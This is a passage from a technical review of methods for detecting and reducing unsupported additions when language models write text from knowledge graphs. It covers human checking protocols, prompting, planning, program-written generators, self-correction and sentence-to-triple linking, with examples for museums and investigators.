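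Replacing special characters in the triples with spaces lowered the three-model average from 0.635 to 0.367 on the WebNLG texts but left it at about 0.72 on the new ones. The researchers suspect that the models had seen the WebNLG pairs in training, and that the change made it harder to recognise which graph belonged with which text. If so, even the 0.635 may overstate how well these judges would do on private data.

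The comparison is less informative about additions. People gave each text one rating for how correctly it represented the triples, so an omission and an addition could lower the rating by the same amount. As with FactSpotter, a metric could agree well with such ratings while detecting few additions. The 29 methods also don't include the two-way entailment check, Data-QuestEval, FactSpotter or XQDT. The three judges were models from 2023 and 2024.

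### A protocol for a long narration

There is no good evidence that any of the automatic methods above works on report-length text. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, proposed careful human annotation as the standard for testing automatic metrics, and used it on computer-written basketball summaries. A related paper by Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, also examines human authors' mistakes, so text that a person has written or edited needs checking too.

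The following protocol combines the methods above for a wall label or case summary. Some evidence supports its parts, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

1. **Set the rules before reading.** Write down whether the text may include background knowledge, how the writer must mark it, and which inferences count as supported.
2. **Check from graph to text.** Mark each triple as correct, wrong or missing. If the text is only meant to cover part of the graph, do this for the triples that the writer selected.
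3. **Split the text into claims.** Replace "they" and "there" with names, and keep the original sentence beside each claim. Treat linking words such as "as", "despite" and "later" as claims of their own.
4. **Name the supporting triples for every claim.** If there are none, the claim is an addition.
5. **Try to make the claim false.** Imagine a situation in which all the cited triples are true and the claim is not. If such a situation is easy to imagine, the triples don't support the claim.

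Step 5 deals with claims that have nearby triples but no real support. The following examples come from a made-up graph about Keller and Brandt.

| Claim in the text | Nearest triples | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Keller died at 70 or 71 | Born 1889; died 1960 | Yes, by subtraction |
| Keller died at 71 | The same two | No, she may have died before her birthday |
| Keller studied at a university in Austria | She attended the University of Graz; the university is in Austria | Yes, from two triples together |
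| Keller studied at Graz and went on to found Linden Press | Her studies and the founding, without dates | No, the order is unknown |
| Brandt painted *Harbour at Dusk* | Brandt is a painter; the painting is in the museum | No, nothing links them |
| Keller founded the press because of her studies | Her studies and the founding | No, neither triple gives a reason |

The checker should confirm that each date in the text matches the graph and is attached to the right event. If the graph dates Keller's first book to 1921, that triple does not support a claim that something was founded in 1921. Words such as "soon", "by then" and "meanwhile" also imply claims about time, and verifying them usually requires at least two dated triples.

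An attribution needs a triple that connects the person to the work or action; it is not enough for both names to appear in the graph. The checker should also compare the verb with the triple's relation, since "nominated for", "received" and "shared" describe different facts about the same prize. In an investigator's file, whether someone "approved", "requested" or "knew about" a payment could have very different legal consequences.

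Causal claims are easy to miss when the sentence has no "because". "After losing the contract, the company moved its money abroad" states the order of events but also suggests that the loss was the reason for the move. Dates in the graph can support the order, but the reason needs a triple about the motive. If the graph has no such triple, the safest rewrite puts the events in separate sentences with their dates.

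Claims that rest on several triples need a stated rule, such as "a person who lives in a city lives in that city's country". A program can apply simple rules like this, and it can count payments more reliably than a person reading a long list. But some claims also depend on the graph being complete. Six triples can support "six firms paid the company", but "only six firms paid the company" also needs an assurance that the graph records every payment. Claims that use "first", "never" or "his only patron" need the same kind of assurance.

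An automatic checker can help with steps 2 to 4, but it can miss errors, so an empty report doesn't prove that the text is correct. The user can estimate how much the checker misses by planting errors in a copy of the narration. If the checker finds 12 of 20 planted additions, it catches about 60%. If it also finds nine real additions, the text probably had about 15, and around six remain. This estimate assumes that the real additions are as easy to find as the planted ones, which is more plausible if the planted errors include invented connections and reasons as well as added facts.

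Two people should check the same sample independently before dividing up the rest. The researchers who annotated KELM did this, measuring their agreement and discussing their differences before they continued separately. If there isn't time to check every claim, they should start with sentences that connect two people, events or objects, since most of the additions Axelsson and Skantze listed were of that kind.

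## Methods that reduce additions or make them traceable

Checking a finished text is slow, and checkers miss some additions, so it helps if the model adds less. Researchers achieved this by trimming the training sentences for a small model they trained themselves, but a museum or an investigator usually works with a model that is already trained. They can still change the prompt, choose the facts before the model writes, have the draft revised, or link its sentences to the evidence.

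### Prompts that define the permitted content

Iarosh, Panchenko and Salnikov (2025), in *On Reducing Factual Hallucinations in Graph-to-Text Generation using Large Language Models*, built up a prompt in stages:

1. They began with "Translate from graph to text" and nothing else.
2. They then told the model to describe every node and edge, use only information in the graph, and leave out titles.
3. They added worked examples, each pairing a graph with a good description.
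4. Finally, they told the model to validate each fact it had written and silently correct any mistakes. It also had to work through the triples one at a time and check that the description used all the words of each.

The paper shows the output of each stage for one small graph, which gives Nie Haisheng's birth date and his occupation, fighter pilot. With the first prompt, Llama 3 8B added that he "is a professional aviator", but it left this out with the second. GPT-4o wrote the same faithful sentence with both prompts.

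The comparison on the 2020 WebNLG test data covered only the first and last stages. AlignScore, a small trained model, estimated how well each text agreed with its graph, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Simple prompt | Final prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.896 | 0.902 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.910 | 0.946 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.883 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.951 |

All four models improved, but the instruction, the examples and the step-by-step work changed together, so we can't tell from the scores which of them helped. The word check also only tests whether the words in the graph appear in the text, not whether the text is supported by the graph. It can catch a missing triple or a misspelled name, but it would miss an invented meeting between Anna Keller and Paul Brandt, because every word of the real triples would still be there. Only the prompt's general request to validate each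 written fact could catch the meeting, and the prompt doesn't explain how to do that.

The error analysis mostly concerns P2, the fine-tuned system that won the 2020 challenge. P2 did worse when one subject had the same relation to several objects. One graph gave an album two record labels, Polydor and Universal, and P2 wrote that Universal had "signed" the album to Polydor, another invented link between real items. No person checked the AlignScores, and P2's average of only 0.151 is hard to believe because the printed examples are mostly correct, with one error each.

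Kochelka and colleagues used a stricter prompt that also forbids the model to infer, assume, embellish or generalise. Read literally, this would rule out sound inferences too, such as working out Keller's approximate age at death from her birth and death years. And as Axelsson and Skantze's experiment showed, a general ban doesn't stop a model from joining facts with words that imply too much. A prompt could name those joins directly. Here is a made-up example:

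> Use only the triples. Do not write that two people met, worked together or influenced each other unless a triple states it. Do not put events in order unless the triples give dates. If nothing connects two facts, use two sentences. Stop when you have used every triple, even if the text is short.

A worked example could then give the two triples about the University of Graz, with the answer "Anna Keller and Paul Brandt both attended the University of Graz." The examples need as much care as the rules, because Hashem and colleagues found more unsupported facts when the examples were real advertisements. The made-up prompt targets the additions that Axelsson and Skantze listed, but its effect is untested. It would probably also make the prose choppier.

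### Choosing the facts before writing

A model that has to write 300 words from five triples needs filler. Planning can avoid this by letting the available facts determine the length. Barla and de Berardinis (2026), in *Competency Questions as Executable Plans*, built such a system around the 1985 Live Aid concerts, with help from the British Music Experience, a museum in Liverpool. A competency question is a plain-language question that a knowledge graph should be able to answer. Designers normally use these questions to test a graph, but here they also form the outline of a story:

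1. The researchers describe two typical visitors, Emma, who is new to the subject, and Luca, an enthusiast.
2. They break each visitor's interests into questions such as "What was [Artist]'s full setlist at [Event]?" and write a database query for each.
3. A planner puts some of these questions in order and fills in the names.
4. A retriever runs the queries and collects the results for each question.
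5. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, selects facts from those results and writes one to three sentences, with instructions to add no new entities or claims. If there are too few facts, the program drops the passage.

A curator can inspect the plan before the model writes any prose. The queries are fixed in advance, so the model can't invent a retrieval step.

The researchers compared three ways of collecting evidence. One used only the query results. Another added short summaries of articles from outlets such as the BBC and CNN, which the researchers had vetted and stored with their sources. The third gave the model a connected neighbourhood of the graph. The ranges below cover two visitors and three story lengths.

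| Evidence | Sentences with support | Evidence used in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Query results | 71–76% | 83–90% |
| Query results and vetted summaries | 66–76% | 90–92% |
| Graph neighbourhood | 12–33% | 11–19% |

(The discussion gives 90.11% as the highest support for query results, but the results list that figure as evidence used. Support in that setting was 76.21%.)

In the main version of the test, a sentence has support if it shares at least two content words with one retrieved fact and the shared words make up more than 22% of all the different words in the two. A faithful paraphrase can fail this test and an invented connection can pass it, so these percentages don't mean that a quarter of the sentences in the first row contained additions. For example, if the retrieved fact is "Keller attended the University of Graz", the invented sentence "Keller and Brandt met at the University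 of Graz" passes because the two share three of their six different content words. The researchers suspect that the low scores for graph neighbourhoods come partly from the test.

One of their stories combined separate facts about two performers, one whose set in Philadelphia included jokes about keeping a jacket on and another who played both venues on the same day by taking Concorde. The story named neither, so a reader could easily take them for one person. Every detail came from the query results, so the plan had excluded outside material but had not prevented a false connection. Giving the model one row of results at a time might reduce such errors, but the text would flow less well. Some passages were already stiff, such as "Live Aid 1985's locationName was John F. Kennedy Stadium".

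Barla and de Berardinis did not include a version without a plan, so their results don't show how many additions planning prevents. They also had no human readers. Setting up the system takes considerable work because someone has to write the questions and queries for each new graph.

### Fixing the wording as well

A stricter approach fixes the sentence patterns in advance, so that no language model writes the final text. In Lango and Dušek (2025), *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, language models write a program that turns triples into sentences. One model writes test cases, others design and code the program, and another analyzes the failures until the program passes the tests. The finished program averages 168 lines of Python.

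Six experts checked texts describing 100 WebNLG graphs. Major hallucinations were unsupported facts, and minor ones were errors such as misspelled names. The figures are percentages of texts.

| System | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Omissions | Awkward or ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (fine-tuned) | 40 | 22 | 25 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (prompted) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 22 |
| Program written by GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 19 |

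The program's count of unsupported facts was zero in 100 texts, but its true rate could still be up to about 3.6%. Llama's count was five, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.06). The program's advantage is clearer for minor errors (p = 0.01). A program can also contain a bad pattern, such as "survived by" for every spouse, but the error would appear in the same form each time, and one correction would remove it everywhere. Two software engineers traced highlighted words in 25 test texts to the responsible line of code, taking under ten seconds on average.

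The program handles only relations that its developers planned for, and unfamiliar date formats caused some failures. On a separate set of factual graphs, a language-model judge rated 73% of the program's texts grammatical, compared with 98% of Llama's. The program could suit thousands of short catalogue entries, but it would not produce an engaging wall label.

### Data stories with their queries attached

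In the data stories of Tietz and colleagues, a person makes the final choice of content, and the published text includes the queries so that readers can rerun them or adapt them to other questions. This is particularly useful for numbers, because a statement such as "The archive holds 1,093 letters" is easier to trust when the query that produced the count is next to it.

The researchers' newer writing tool, LODEON, has an AI assistant that suggests queries, charts and ways to continue the story. They tried the tool at a workshop with about 60 participants, roughly half of whom joined the online polls. Participants generally found the tool useful, but mostly rated the assistant's results between 2 and 4 out of 10. The assistant sometimes gave unreliable answers, especially for counts, and these looked as trustworthy as the correct ones. The researchers have since worked on the assistant,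 but they conclude that attaching a query to every claim is necessary but not sufficient.

A query can be wrong and still return a plausible number. Even a correct query supports only its result, and the sentence beside it may claim more. For example, a query could return Keller and Brandt as former students of the same university, and the prose could say they met there. Readers would have to compare the prose with the query result to notice the addition, and few open sources without a reason to. A smaller problem is that the results of live queries change with the graph while the prose stays the same.

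### Why self-correction can fail

Asking a model to check its own draft takes little extra work, but the model then reads the source and the faulty draft together, and the draft can influence how it interprets the source. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, using pictures, audio, video and text as sources. In one example, a model captioned a photograph of a wakeboarder and wrote that the tow rope was attached to a boat, although no boat is visible. If the same model checks that caption, it may accept the boat because the caption mentions one and boats usually tow wakeboarders.

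Their system, TIGER, separates the two readings:

1. The model lists the facts in the source as triples before any draft exists.
2. It writes a draft, then lists the draft's claims as triples without looking at the source.
3. A program compares the two lists and gives every claim a risk score.
4. The model looks at the source again and revises only the claims with the highest risk. Steps 2 to 4 repeat a few times, with each revision serving as the new draft.

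The risk of a claim *f* is

$$r(f)=(1-s(f))+\lambda\,c(f)$$

where *s* measures how closely the claim matches a fact from the source, *c* measures how strongly it conflicts with one, and λ sets the weight of conflicts. An addition should have a low *s*, and a contradiction a high *c*.

Zhao and colleagues tested the parts separately on photographs, using Qwen2.5-Omni 7B. Similarity to human captions is a BERTScore, where higher is better.

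| Method | Captions with an absent object | Similarity to human captions |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.0% | 0.588 |
| Model comments on its own draft | 8.0% | 0.528 |
| Separate fact lists, comments in prose | 7.0% | 0.603 |
| Separate fact lists, ranked by risk | 5.0% | 0.643 |

Ordinary self-correction made the captions worse on both measures. The rise from 7% to 8% is weak evidence by itself because the unrevised score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three runs. Volcano, an existing method that also shows the model its draft, left the rate at 7% for this model and lowered it from 6% to 4% for another. Self-correction can therefore amplify hallucinations, as the title states, but it doesn't always.

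The test closest to a long narration used reports on five disasters. The sources were social media posts, news and images, and for one hurricane they yielded a list of 387 facts. TIGER raised the reports' average precision from 0.65 to 0.96. Recall also rose, from 0.60 to 0.65, so the gain in precision did not come merely from deleting text. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only one day from each disaster and one small model. TIGER also took about five times as long as writing a caption once.

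### Adapting fact-level repair to a knowledge graph

If the source is already a knowledge graph, no facts need to be extracted from it, which removes one cause of error. Because extraction can miss facts, TIGER counts some of the support for a well-supported claim towards other claims about the same entity. If the text correctly states that Keller founded Linden Press, that could lower the risk score of an invented claim about her patron. It would be safer to switch this feature off when the list of supplied triples is complete. Zhao and colleagues also note that triples are less suited to causal and abstract content, which is where many additions occur.

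Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested a similar remedy on WebNLG. Their XQDT model labelled the mismatches between graph and text, and another model used these labels to revise the text. They prompted the second model to treat the labels as suggestions and make the smallest change that fixes a real problem. They also tried the reverse task, repairing a graph that a program had extracted from a text. These are the results after three rounds of revision by Llama 3.1 8B.

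| Feedback | Text written from a graph (BLEU) | Graph extracted from a text (exact F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None, original output | 53.8 | 67.5 |
| The model's own | 47.3 | 57.9 |
| XQDT labels | 53.9 | 70.7 |

The model's own feedback made results worse on both tasks. XQDT's labels clearly improved the graphs but hardly changed the texts' score, perhaps because the original texts came from a strong fine-tuned system. Self-correction with the larger Llama 3.3 70B raised BLEU slightly, to 54.2, so the harm depends partly on which model does the revising.

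BLEU is also a poor way to measure this remedy, since removing one invented clause barely changes the score. The study doesn't count how many additions the revisions removed. Its two printed examples of text repair fix an omission and two wrong or missing relations, but neither removes an addition. In one of them, the first round added a missing music genre but left two albums in the wrong order, and the second round corrected the order.

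### Deleting or rewriting a flagged claim

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three ways to repair an unsupported claim: deleting it, replacing it with wording from the source, or having a model rewrite it. The comparison used 916 texts that a detector had flagged, 578 of them written from structured data. When the other repairs failed, the program deleted the claim. Three language models judged the results.

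| Repair | Flagged by Qwen | Flagged by Llama | Flagged by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Source wording | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but they disagreed so widely about the rates that none of these columns is a reliable count of the remaining errors. Deletion removed the most errors but kept only 64.3% of the text on average, while rewriting kept 80.1%.

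Much of the removed text was probably sound, since human annotators found that only 40% of the claims the checker flagged were unsupported. The program also edited 83.5% of the texts that had no errors. Replacement could also go badly wrong. In one case, the program replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its "scattered and overwhelming" menu, which had a source but answered a different question. An investigator may accept heavy deletion, but a museum would do better to send flagged claims to an editor.

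### Linking sentences to triples

Some systems show where the text came from without changing it. *Semantic Bundling* (Coscia, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for studying large document collections as graphs. The user selects part of the graph, and GPT-5.2 summarises it under instructions to describe only the relations there. The program splits the summary into sentences and links each triple to the sentence it best supports. Clicking a sentence highlights its triples, and each triple leads to the original documents.

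The program matches sentences to triples using a model that rates similarity of meaning. The best match is the triple most similar to the sentence, but the sentence may not follow from it. For example, "Keller and Brandt met at the University of Graz" could link to the two attendance triples and look confirmed, even though attending the same university doesn't mean they met there.

The links would be more useful if the summary said "Both attended the University of Graz. They became close friends." The attendance triples would then probably link to the first sentence, and the second would have no links, which should make a reader suspicious of it. Readers can therefore use these links to spot an addition that has its own sentence, but they may miss one that shares a sentence with real facts, which is another reason to ask for short, separate sentences.

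One of the researchers' examples may overgeneralize. The film reviews they describe compare Matthew McConaughey favourably with one co-star, Anne Hathaway, but in the generated label he overshadows "co-stars" in general.

Coscia and colleagues demonstrate the interface with film reviews and a fictional detective. They state that they have not run a controlled user study, so it is unknown whether the links help people catch errors. The closest evidence is from Chu and colleagues, who found that links to supporting passages alone did not help readers find contradictions.

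### The dispute over true additions

A curator may find that a text faithful to the graph makes a poor wall label, because visitors come to learn something and five triples about Marie Curie don't explain why radium mattered. An investigator worries instead about unsupported additions. Coscia and colleagues give the example of a model that infers a plausible motive connecting two people when no document supports it. They argue that every claim in a case file must be attributable to evidence.

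The two sides agree on more than it seems, because a curator wants true context, and what the model writes from memory is unchecked. They disagree over whether a claim may come from outside the graph if someone has checked it. Barla and de Berardinis's vetted summaries meet the curator's need, since each has a recorded source and access date. They also made the stories harder to read, with a reading-ease score of about 43 to 48 instead of 60.

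Curators can also add the missing fact to the graph before the model writes. Students who wrote data stories for Tietz and colleagues found gaps in the NFDI4Culture graph, and its maintainers later filled several of them. Adding facts this way keeps the text faithful and improves the graph, but it is slow and works better for lasting facts than for general explanation.

Background information can mislead an investigator even when it is true and sourced. If a summary places a general sentence about money laundering after a record of a payment, readers may think the payment is an example of money laundering. The safest choice is to leave such background out or put it in a separate section.

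A compromise is to mark sentences that state facts from the graph differently from sentences that add information. A label could print "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and discovered radium" as catalogue text, then add "She worked in Paris with her husband, Pierre" under the heading "Background", with its own source. Sentences that mix the two kinds need to be split first. Each sentence then has to be checked against the triples, because a model that mistakes an inference for a fact will also mark it wrongly.

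KARLA's training texts already tag the values that come from triples, and Barla and de Berardinis's system records the evidence for each sentence. But neither Barla and de Berardinis nor Coscia and colleagues tested whether readers understand such marks or catch more errors with them. Marks could also mislead readers who take "from the catalogue" to mean that someone has verified the whole sentence. A useful test would plant invented connections both in sentences marked "from the catalogue" and in other sentences, then compare how many of them readers find with the marks shown and hidden.
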